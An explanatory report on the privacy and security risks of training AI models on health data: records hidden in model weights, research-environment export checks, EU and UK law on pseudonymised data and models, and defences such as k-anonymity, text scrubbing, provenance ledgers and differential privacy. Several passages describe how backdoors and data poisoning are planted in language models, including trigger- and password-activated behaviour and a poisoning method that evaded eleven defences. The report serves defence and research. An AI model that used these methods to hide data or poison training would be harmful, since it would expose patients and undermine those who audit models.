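A stronger defence is to make larger changes to the weights as the model leaves the organisation. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model further at that point, changing some layers more than others, to corrupt any hidden data without harming the model's performance. In tests on medical images, including chest X-rays, the defence disrupted the leading attacks and made the stolen images useless for training, while the models kept their performance.

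That would frustrate a thief who wants to build a competing model. It protects patients less, because an X-ray too blurred to train on might still show that someone has an enlarged heart. An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to store the data in a way that survives it, which Thellier and colleagues discuss as an open challenge. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) continues the work on attacks, again with a focus on medical images.

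### Accidental memorisation and malicious files

Models mostly memorise rare or repeated records by accident, but someone who stores records in a model on purpose can pick any patient, however typical. Removing duplicates and training for fewer passes won't stop someone who controls the training code.

Malicious code in a model file is a different problem, because it threatens the computer that loads the model. Some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights, and the instructions may run as soon as someone opens the file. They could then steal passwords or copy files. Virus scanners can catch some of this code, and a format that allows only numbers excludes it. Neither measure protects the training data, because records hidden in the weights are stored as ordinary numbers and don't need to run.

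### Why inspecting tables doesn't prepare staff to inspect weights

Many health datasets are available only in trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking copies away. Researchers can usually take out their results once staff have checked them.

In a table, the checker looks for counts so small that they could describe one person. The Oversight Committee at UK Biobank describes guidance for researchers to suppress very small counts and round the others. Each figure on a public website that displays summary statistics should be based on at least 100 participants. If a row describes one woman, born in March 1951, who had a rare operation, the checker can see the problem and send the table back.

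A model's weights have no rows or counts to check. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that research environments lacked mature processes and tools for AI models and relied on manual checking that was "likely not fit for purpose". It warns that a model isn't safe merely because a checker can't see anything revealing in it.

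The alternative is to test the model with simulated attacks before releasing it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a software package that runs such attacks on a trained model to measure how much it reveals. The package can also assess some risks before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on a model that staff will refuse to release. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guidance page for people who check research outputs, the UK project GRAIMATTER produced the first guidance and automatic tools, which the SACRO project extended and simplified. The page describes the subject as still developing rapidly.

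Simulated attacks are a reasonable way to check for accidental memorisation. Staff can withhold some patients' records from the researchers and use them as the comparison group in a membership inference test.

Deliberately hidden records could pass the same test. Data hidden in the last digits of the weights barely affects the model's answers, so an attack that compares those answers will find nothing. If the model outputs the records only when given a special input, the checker has to guess that input, which is as hard as finding a backdoor's trigger. A detector built for one method of hiding data, like the detector Amit and colleagues propose, may do better against that method but still miss others.

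It is unclear how often the current checks would catch a deliberate theft. To find out, researchers could give staff at several environments some clean models and some with known hidden records, without saying which were which. The true-positive rate would be the share of hidden records the staff found, and the false-positive rate would be the share of clean models they rejected.

### Three policies on trained models

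Research organisations in the UK treat trained models very differently. UK LLC (the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration), which combines data from long-running population studies, has a policy on them dating from May 2026. HIC (the Health Informatics Centre at the University of Dundee) sets out its approach in *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* and *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. UK Biobank's rules are in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*.

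| Organisation | Bringing a trained model in | Taking a trained model out |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| HIC | Allowed if the files pass a check for malware and HIC may lawfully hold any data in the model | Allowed after a risk assessment and a technical review; staff use simulated attacks to measure what the model reveals |
| UK Biobank | Controls on uploads from untrusted sources are planned | Allowed if the researcher decides that the model can't reproduce participants' data or stand in for them |

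According to an earlier version of UK LLC's policy, the export ban is meant to prevent accidental leaks of participants' data in a model's weights. A ban also blocks deliberate theft through approved exports, whatever method the thief uses, without staff having to detect it. But it hampers research, because nobody can test the model on patients elsewhere or use it in a clinic, and other scientists can't check the published results by running the same model. UK LLC encourages researchers to share their code inside the environment instead, and says it will review the policy as the risks become clearer.

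Under UK Biobank's policy, researchers must decide for themselves, before sharing a trained model, whether it could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones, or otherwise give someone the benefits of access to the data. If it could, sharing the model counts as sharing the data and breaks the contract. If not, they may pass the model to third parties.

The rule helps honest researchers know what to look for, but a thief can lie. An honest researcher whose training code has been tampered with might also give the wrong answer. Researchers must also return the model's weights to UK Biobank, which can share them with other researchers, so records hidden in the weights could spread through an official channel.

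UK Biobank's other rules don't settle whether a model may leave the Research Analysis Platform. *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows researchers to download only summary results, such as graphs and statistics, that contain no information about individuals. It doesn't mention trained models. A model's weights might count as a summary of half a million people or as a copy of some of their records, depending on what the weights stored during training.

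### What UK Biobank plans to check

UK Biobank had started work on an "airlock", which will check each file before it leaves the platform, before the Xianyu listings appeared. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, a notice to researchers, says that no data will leave without going through it. For trained models, the planned controls on uploads could matter as much as these export checks, because tampered training code from outside must be uploaded before it can hide data in a model.

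Collins planned to start by checking a limited number of files by hand and to automate the process by early 2027. The Oversight Committee's report gives that date in one place and April to June in another. The Committee estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

The most detailed public description of the automated system is a tender notice, UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026). One part will apply rules to each file to score how much sensitive information it seems to contain, and another will score the researcher's credibility. Each file will get a red, amber or green rating, and the credibility score will help determine how people review the amber ones.

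The notice doesn't mention trained models. Rules that look for participant codes or for one row per person would find neither in a file of weights. The developers could rate every model file amber or red to stop it from leaving automatically, but a reviewer would then need a way to test it. UK Biobank chose a supplier in May and published details of the contract on 28 August, so the final design may cover more than the notice does.

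Another weakness of the credibility score is that a person who borrows a colleague's login, as reportedly happened in two of the Xianyu cases, may also get the colleague's score.

The committee writes that once the checks are in place, "the occurrence of the Incident should no longer be possible". This is reasonable for tables like the ones on Xianyu, if the checks work well, but it doesn't extend to trained models. The committee is concerned that model weights could reproduce participants' data, which is a reason to check models separately.

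### Has anyone stolen data this way?

No well-known data theft has been traced to records hidden in a model's weights. The attacks by Song, Amit and their colleagues were research demonstrations. A real theft would be hard to notice, because the export could be approved and the model would work as promised.

Such thefts are probably rare, though, because most thieves have had easier options. The people behind the Xianyu listings apparently needed only a login and a table renamed as results. Someone who wanted the records of a few famous patients could more easily photograph the screen. Hiding records in a model's weights requires control over the training, permission to export the model and someone outside who knows how to recover them.

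As checks on tables improve, a thief who can no longer export half a million rows as "results" might find it worth the effort to use a model file instead, especially at an organisation that inspects every table but lets researchers vouch for their own models.

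## When does the law treat pseudonymised data and trained models as personal data?

An organisation that holds personal data in the EU must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people about the use, keep the data secure and report serious breaches. These duties do not apply to anonymous data, so a company with a table of coded patient records, or a model trained on one, has a strong incentive to call it anonymous.

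Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replacing names with codes counts as pseudonymisation only if the organisation separately stores and protects the key and any other information that could link the codes back to people. A hospital that keeps the key in the same folder as the coded table does not meet this definition.

Under a separate test, data are personal if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. The EU's Court of Justice does not count a means if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, either because the law forbids using it or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. There is no percentage threshold for "insignificant".

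### Why the answer depends on who holds the data

The leading case began with a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the SRB could link the code to the person who wrote the comment.

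Several authors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, agreed and argued in court that coded data are personal as long as the key exists somewhere.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU rejected the argument that pseudonymised data are always personal. They may not be personal for a recipient who can't reverse the pseudonymisation and can't identify anyone by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. But if the recipient might pass the data to a third party who could identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the third party. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the court interprets in line with the GDPR.

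The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte despite using the codes. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who everyone was.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that a company processing data on a client's behalf must treat the data as personal if they are personal for that client. For the invented hospitals, the results would probably be as follows.

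| Who holds the coded table | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first hospital | Personal | It has the key |
| The joining team and the labelling contractor | Personal | They work for the partners, who can identify patients |
| The insurer | Personal | It can match claims and dates with its own customer files |
| An independent research institute without the key | Possibly anonymous | It depends on whether the institute could identify anyone from the other columns, or pass the table to someone who could |

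### The IQVIA decision

IQVIA, an American health data company, runs two large databases in France, one of prescription records from about 14,000 pharmacies and one of consultation records from doctors. In the pharmacies, software extracts each patient's year of birth, sex and prescriptions, and turns the national health insurance identifier into a code. Two outside companies then transform the code again before the records reach IQVIA.

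On 26 May 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in decision SAN-2026-008. The CNIL's summary of the decision, *Health data* (2026), explains that the company had always treated the records as personal data and had obtained official authorisations on that basis. After the SRB ruling, the company argued that the records were anonymous and that data protection law didn't apply.

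IQVIA argued that it couldn't identify patients by any practical and lawful means, had no intention of trying and was forbidden to by its contracts, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood in *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026). The CNIL rejected each of these points. It reasoned that IQVIA had designed the whole chain from the pharmacy counter onwards, whereas Deloitte had only received coded comments. It also said that a contractual ban is not a legal prohibition, and that a company's intentions don't affect what it is able to do.

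The CNIL also showed that identification was possible. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA €5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) recounts that the official in charge of the case looked at an open Facebook group for people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease. The names, treatment dates, prescriptions and places of care in the posts were enough to pick out one patient in the pharmacy database within minutes.

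This linkage attack used a favourable target, someone with a rare disease who had written about it in public. It doesn't show how many of the millions of other patients were identifiable. Stephenson Harwood objects that the CNIL never assessed how likely anyone was to use such means, although the legal test refers to means "reasonably likely" to be used. Under the EDPB's draft, which takes a middle position, a lack of motivation should not count, because motives change and are hard to prove, but regulators should weigh what the identified data would be worth to an intruder against the effort and the risk.

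The fine was for breaking the conditions of the authorisations and for related failures. Inspectors checked four pharmacies for patient notices, and none was telling customers about IQVIA. The company also had no automatic way to detect unusual searches by authorised staff, so an employee could have reconstructed a relative's treatment history without triggering an alert.

### One identifiable patient is enough

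The CNIL held that if anyone can identify one person in a dataset by reasonable means, the entire dataset is personal data. The EDPB's draft similarly treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it.

Large tables will rarely pass. Suppose 500,000 patients each have a one in 100,000 chance of being identifiable from public information, independently of each other. On average five of them are identifiable, and the chance that nobody is identifiable is

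$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{500{,}000} \approx e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%$$

In a table of 500 patients with the same individual risk, the chance would be 99.5%.

A lucky guess does not count as identification. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone uses a company dataset to infer employees' salaries and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The inference isn't reliable enough to treat anybody differently, so it does not make the data personal.

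### What a theft changes

Under the EDPB's draft, whether data is personal may depend on the abilities of people such as thieves and dishonest employees, so weak security can make data personal. In one example, a media company wants to give a public authority coded information and keep the originals on a poorly protected server. The information is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for foreign hackers, who could intercept the transfer and then break into the server for the originals.

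A breach can also turn anonymous data into personal data. If the anonymity depended on a secret, such as a key, and someone steals it, the organisation must work out whether it has to notify the regulator and the people affected.

The draft treats leaks more leniently in its example of a research institute with a well-protected table of patients. The institute concludes that leaked data is extremely unlikely to reach friends and relatives, who might know that a patient is in the table. UK Biobank, which is under British law, could hardly make that argument about files that sat on a public code-sharing site.

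### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A model contains weights instead of records, but the EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that this doesn't always make it anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, including by probabilistic methods. The likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both likelihoods depend on the means reasonably likely to be used.

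Regulators have to decide case by case whether a trained model counts as personal data, and they expect evidence. The privacy association IAPP, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, describes a thorough, documented evaluation of the risk of identification. The law firm William Fry notes that this evaluation has to cover membership inference as well as inversion attacks, which reconstruct training data from a model's behaviour. Developers can also cite steps they took before or during training, such as removing identifying details or limiting how much one record could affect the weights.

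The EDPB's 2026 draft adds a way to tell memorisation from sound inference. The developer trains one model on the full training data and another on the same data without one patient's records. If both models predict the patient's HIV infection equally well, the prediction comes from general medical patterns and doesn't count against anonymity. If only the model trained on the full data can predict it, that model has retained something about the patient. Training a new model for every patient would be far too expensive, so in practice a developer would compare patients inside and outside the training set.

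In the EDPB's opinion, if a model is anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

### Legal duties to prevent poisoning

The GDPR covers poisoning only indirectly, by requiring security that protects the integrity of personal data and reflects the state of the art. The IQVIA decision shows that this standard changes over time. When the CNIL authorised the pharmacy database in 2018, it accepted the company's login methods, which didn't include a second factor such as a one-time code. By 2026 it found that they "no longer correspond to the current state of the art", according to *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller* by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A hospital that approved its data checks before researchers showed how few poisoned records an attacker needs might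 face the same criticism.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). It also covers attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no detection rate, and providers could not meet a duty to guarantee that a model has no backdoors, given the proofs that some are undetectable.

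The hospitals' disease model would probably count as high-risk if it needed outside approval as a medical device. The insurer's fraud detector probably would not count, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not the detection of false claims. Article 15 may therefore not apply to the model that a dishonest clinic has most reason to poison.

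Article 15 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend both the AI Act and the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It would postpone the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply to a disease model that is a medical device.

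### The attempt to redefine personal data

The Commission also proposed writing a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The member states did not accept this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the current definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the definition could change. For now, the existing wording and the SRB ruling apply.

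### Does cheaper reidentification change what is "reasonably likely"?

In the EU, anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood of identifying someone is no longer insignificant. That likelihood can change over time because the test considers cost, time and technology. In its draft, the EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of reidentification, and recommends checking periodically whether the likelihood is still insignificant.

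The change matters most for people nobody would have searched for individually. Suppose a human investigator spends five hours on each person at $60 an hour, or $300 in total, while an agent costs $3 per person, within the range Lermen and colleagues reported. Neither price is a serious obstacle to identifying one patient, but for 10,000 patients the cost falls from $3 million to $30,000.

Easy searches don't help identify a patient if nobody has mentioned the hospital stay outside the hospital. The EDPB accepts that time and cost can still matter when the additional information is scattered or hard to reach, though less so if it is public.

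Legal bans also protect less when breaking them is cheap. Under the draft, people are assumed to obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as earlier breaches or gains that outweigh the costs and risks. When an attack costs $3, even a small gain could outweigh the cost.

The UK regulator, the ICO, uses a "motivated intruder" test, in which the organisation imagines a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge and wants to identify somebody in the data. This intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who might know more, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit crimes. The test covers the use of AI agents without any change to its wording. A competent person without special training can now hand the searching to an agent, so data that passed the test a few years ago may fail it today.

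US law is less responsive to improvements in reidentification. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, given what other information is reasonably available, and that judgement should change as agents get better at identifying people. Or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic detail below the level of a state, and every part of a date except the year, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

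The invented hospital table would not qualify under this second route, because it contains birth months and admission dates. But a table with only birth years and rare diagnoses could qualify, even if an agent could easily match some of the patients to their public posts, as long as the hospital didn't know this was possible.

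## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Before joining any tables, the three hospitals and the insurer can leave out columns that the model doesn't need, so that a thief has fewer facts to match when trying to reidentify patients. But the dates and diagnoses most likely to single out a patient are often the ones that help to detect the disease.

### Coarser attributes

The partners can also keep a column but make its values less precise. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. In this invented example, *k* is 3 after the change.

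| Original sex and birth month | Original postcode | Released sex and decade | Released area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, March 1951 | LS6 | Woman, 1950s | LS | Asthma |
| Woman, July 1954 | LS2 | Woman, 1950s | LS | Diabetes |
| Woman, May 1958 | LS9 | Woman, 1950s | LS | Depression |
| Man, January 1962 | LS4 | Man, 1960s | LS | Hepatitis C |
| Man, June 1965 | LS7 | Man, 1960s | LS | Hepatitis C |
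| Man, October 1969 | LS1 | Man, 1960s | LS | Hepatitis C |

An attacker looking for the woman born in March 1951 can't tell which of three rows is hers. An attacker looking for the man born in June 1965 can't tell which row is his either, but still learns that he has hepatitis C, because all three men whose rows could be his have it.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a British standard for health data that sets *k* at 5, which is hard to reach in a detailed table. In the table of 500,000 people, an attacker who knew a woman's sex, birth month and rare operation could expect 0.35 other people to match. Releasing only the year of birth raises that number to about 4.2, on the same simple assumptions, and cuts her chance of being unique from 70% to under 2%. About 40% of such patients would still be in a group smaller than five. Five-year age bands would raise the number of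 other matches to about 21, but adding the month of admission would bring it back to 0.35. The partners would have to coarsen every column an attacker might know about, and a table with dozens of dated diagnoses per patient would lose much of its value.

### Tools that scrub text

Doctors' notes have no columns to coarsen, so hospitals use programs that find and mask identifying passages. Krčo and colleagues tested 12 of these tools on texts about 100 invented people with attributes from US census data. A language model wrote the texts, which included transcripts of medical appointments. The researchers then used the same model to try to recover the details from the masked versions. They counted a person as reidentified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts to give a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US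 population.

| How the text gives the details | No masking | Average of 12 tools | Microsoft's Azure tool | GPT-4.1 with a prompt by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In standard form | 100% | 44% | 22% | 26% |
| In slang or odd formatting | 98% | 69% | 33% | 58% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% | 21% | 19% |

Azure did best on the first two rows, but it deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 was more precise but needed more computing power. With only 100 people, the small gaps between the two tools could be due to chance.

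These rates are too high for a typical patient because Krčo and colleagues selected people whose five chosen attributes would identify them with more than 90% probability. Still, the tools barely helped when the text only implied a fact, and some were much worse outside English. On standard identifiers, the attacker beat Microsoft's Presidio tool 48% of the time in English and 88% in Spanish.

One method rewrites the text repeatedly, using a language model as the attacker. It cut the rate for standard identifiers to 2% when given a list of the exact 15 attributes to hide, but the rate was 44% when the list included only five of them. A hospital rarely knows in advance which details in a note will identify somebody.

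### Signed records of origin

Coarsening and scrubbing don't stop poisoning. To counter it, NSA and its partners recommend a ledger of where each record came from and who changed it. People can add entries but can't alter old ones, and whoever revises the data signs the revision cryptographically. The training program checks the database's certificate before each run and stops if the check fails.

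Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the pictures. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the list's publisher included a hash of each picture, anyone downloading the dataset can detect the swap and discard the file.

Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before one, leaving editors no time to remove it. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. As with the clinic's false claims, a hash of the finished snapshot wouldn't reveal the false text. Pages collected from the open web often have no trusted original to compare with. NSA suggests trusting only material that appears on many separate sites,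 but this won't help the insurer when only one clinic knows whether a treatment took place.

The ledger is more useful after a fraud comes to light. If investigators expose the dishonest clinic a year later, the partners can find every record it supplied and every model trained on them. Computing hashes takes little processing power. The larger burden is probably staff time, since people have to sign each revision and protect the signing keys, though the guidance gives no figures.

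### Filters for suspect data

Filters are meant to catch data that were bad from the start, usually by flagging records unlike the rest. They can work well on crudely poisoned data, such as gibberish or obvious propaganda.

Filters do much worse when the poison looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested them on 5,040 clean examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model leak proprietary data. Most set-ups caught none of the poison. The best missed more than half of it and scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

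In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defenders far more help. They instructed a language model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts, such as a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the country or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name the UK as their favourite country. None of 11 defences reliably stopped this, including a filter given exact details of the attack and a program that reworded every answer. The same kinds of filter did stop standard poisoning in the researchers' tests.

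This attack needs a large share of the data, though. Its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, and the main experiments used only poisoned examples. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could carry out the attack, but a clinic that submits a few hundred bills could not. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model. Their audits of finished models sometimes detected a problem, but did worse when a password activated the behaviour.

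### Differential privacy and its limit on attackers

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model, so nobody has to decide which records are suspect.

Let $S$ be a dataset with a patient's record and $S'$ the same dataset without it. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. In the standard definition, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give it in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a training process $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible models $E$,

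$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

The same must hold with $S$ and $S'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, often less than one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $E$ be all the models for which an attacker's test answers "this patient was in the training data". If the patient was in the data, the probability of that answer is the test's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

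$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

*On Choosing the $\mu$ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the same limit as a ratio for the case where $\delta$ is zero. The limit applies to every possible test, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

The next table shows what this allows at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring $\delta$. The last column assumes that one candidate in a hundred was in the training data.

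| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing. The swapped version of the definition gives 99.97%, which is no more useful.

A large $\varepsilon$ doesn't always mean weak protection, because a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair describes a training process poorly. Gomez and colleagues examined a private image classifier for which the reported pair allowed an attack a true-positive rate of up to 99.95% at a false-positive rate of 10%. The full curve of possible error rates lowered that limit to 61%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same curve would limit the attack to about 6%. Developers who publish only $\varepsilon = 8$ may therefore be understating their model's protection, but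 nobody else can tell without the full curve.

### How private training works, and why poison doesn't break it

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes two changes that private training makes to each training step. The first, called clipping, limits each record's contribution to the weight update to a maximum length $C$. The second adds random noise with standard deviation $C\sigma$ to the combined contribution of the batch (the records used in that step), where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. An unusual patient's record can therefore contribute no more than $C$, and the noise hides much of that contribution.

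The guarantee covers any two datasets that differ by one record, even if both contain the same poison. Tramèr and colleagues note that it therefore protects a patient even in a poisoned dataset. Mislabelled copies of a record can still increase the leak, but not beyond the cap. By the same reasoning, tampered starting weights can't break the guarantee for the hospitals' own records, provided that the hospitals run the private training honestly. A supplier who controls the training code can leave out the noise.

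Differential privacy's $\varepsilon$ is 250 times as large for a group of 250 records as for a single record, so the guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from using 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Likewise, if each note counts as a separate record and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the guarantee for a patient with ten notes can be as weak as $\varepsilon = 20$. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent sound inferences, such as working out from a prescription that a patient has HIV.

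### What private training costs

Chen and colleagues poisoned a dataset of small photographs with wrong labels to expose members of the training set, then compared three defences. Without a defence, the attack's AUC was 0.930. An undefended model trained on clean data was 84.8% accurate.

| Defence | Attack's AUC | Accuracy of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training early | 0.566 | 84.9% |
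| A penalty on large weights | 0.521 | 80.6% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon \approx 3.1$ | 0.533 | 73.5% |

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points and protected no better than the simple penalty. But the attack was weak and used no reference models, and the first two defences don't guarantee protection against a stronger attack.

For large language models, the best-documented case is VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained from scratch with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) tested about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. However, VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy science questions, the scores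 were 51.8% and 71.3%. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training data. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Private training also needs very large batches to average out the noise. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, and the training ran on 2,048 specialised chips. A group of three hospitals could hardly match this scale, but it could fine-tune an existing model privately.

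Fine-tuning with differential privacy can make a model's writing less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on encyclopedia articles about AI products that didn't exist when its original training ended. They then had it write such articles and checked the claims. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With differential privacy, 33.8% were correct at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$, slightly below the 32.9% of the original model, which had never seen the articles. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the model had apparently learned almost nothing about the new products but still wrote about them.

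VaultGemma had a similar problem. On science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

Private training reduces accuracy most on rare facts. In a small experiment with invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning taught a model facts that appeared only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. This matches the theory that accuracy on rare cases depends on memorising them. A private model that writes discharge letters might be accurate about diabetes but invent details about a disease that only two patients in its training data have.

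Better engineering may narrow the gap but probably won't close it. Ertan and van Dijk proved that for one pass through the data in $M$ updates, either the noise level $\sigma$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ or the strongest attacker does far better than guessing. This threshold is 0.27 for 1,000 updates and 0.19 for a million. Below it, that attacker could have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 28% each, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, noise at the threshold lowered accuracy substantially. The proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, but someone who only queries the finished model sees much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) explores theoretically why weak guarantees can still protect against such realistic attackers.

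### Federated learning

If the hospitals used federated learning and shared only model updates, a thief would have no merged table to steal. But an update can reveal the records behind it, because one training step can contain a complete copy of a record. The data traps in tampered models work for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malicious central server chose the model's structure to reconstruct the participants' records. They also cite work in which participants adjusted their updates during training to learn about each other's data.

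Encrypting the updates hides them from the server but, as with encrypted joint training, also hides any poisoning. Federated learning avoids pooling data, but it still needs differential privacy to limit what the updates and the final model reveal. The NSA warns that the computing power such techniques require may limit their use in practice.

### Access limits, logs and planted records

The NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so the partners should guard the disease model as carefully as the records it was trained on. Query limits also help against slow attacks. The easiest text that Hayes and colleagues tried to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts, or 230 days at 1,000 queries a day. Query limits don't help against a false claim with a trigger, because the trigger needs to reach the model only once.

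A model's weights contain no record of who used it, so the partners need logs on a separate system that the model's engineers can't edit, and someone has to read them. NSA's guidance suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually mean drift, while abrupt ones may mean an attack. The partners could use this rule of thumb to detect an attack that halves fraud recall, but not a backdoor that lets through five frauds in a million payments.

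Planted records can show that data have leaked. The partners could add invented patients to the table and give each recipient a different set, so that a copy found online could be traced to the recipient it came from. If a thief advertised a sample of 1,000 rows from the table of 500,000, 20 planted patients would give only about a 4% chance that the sample contained one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,500 planted patients, and analysts would have to remove them all before doing any research.

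Markers in text can likewise show that somebody trained a model on it, but the thief may filter them out. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which made no attempt to disguise its markers, found that a standard quality filter rated every one as low quality.

### Fixed rules and retraining

A backdoor in the fraud detector can't disable a rule that runs outside it. The insurer could send every claim above a set limit to a person, whatever the model's score. If 0.5% of a million claims were above the limit, investigators would have 5,000 more to check, on top of the roughly 11,000 alerts the model already produces. This would catch the large frauds that a reliable trigger makes tempting, if the investigators recognise them. A criminal who learns the limit can stay below it, but would then have to submit many more claims to steal the same amount.

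Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence with continuous monitoring. If monitoring reveals a backdoor, repairing the weights may leave part of it behind, so it is safer to retrain the model from data and code that predate the attack.

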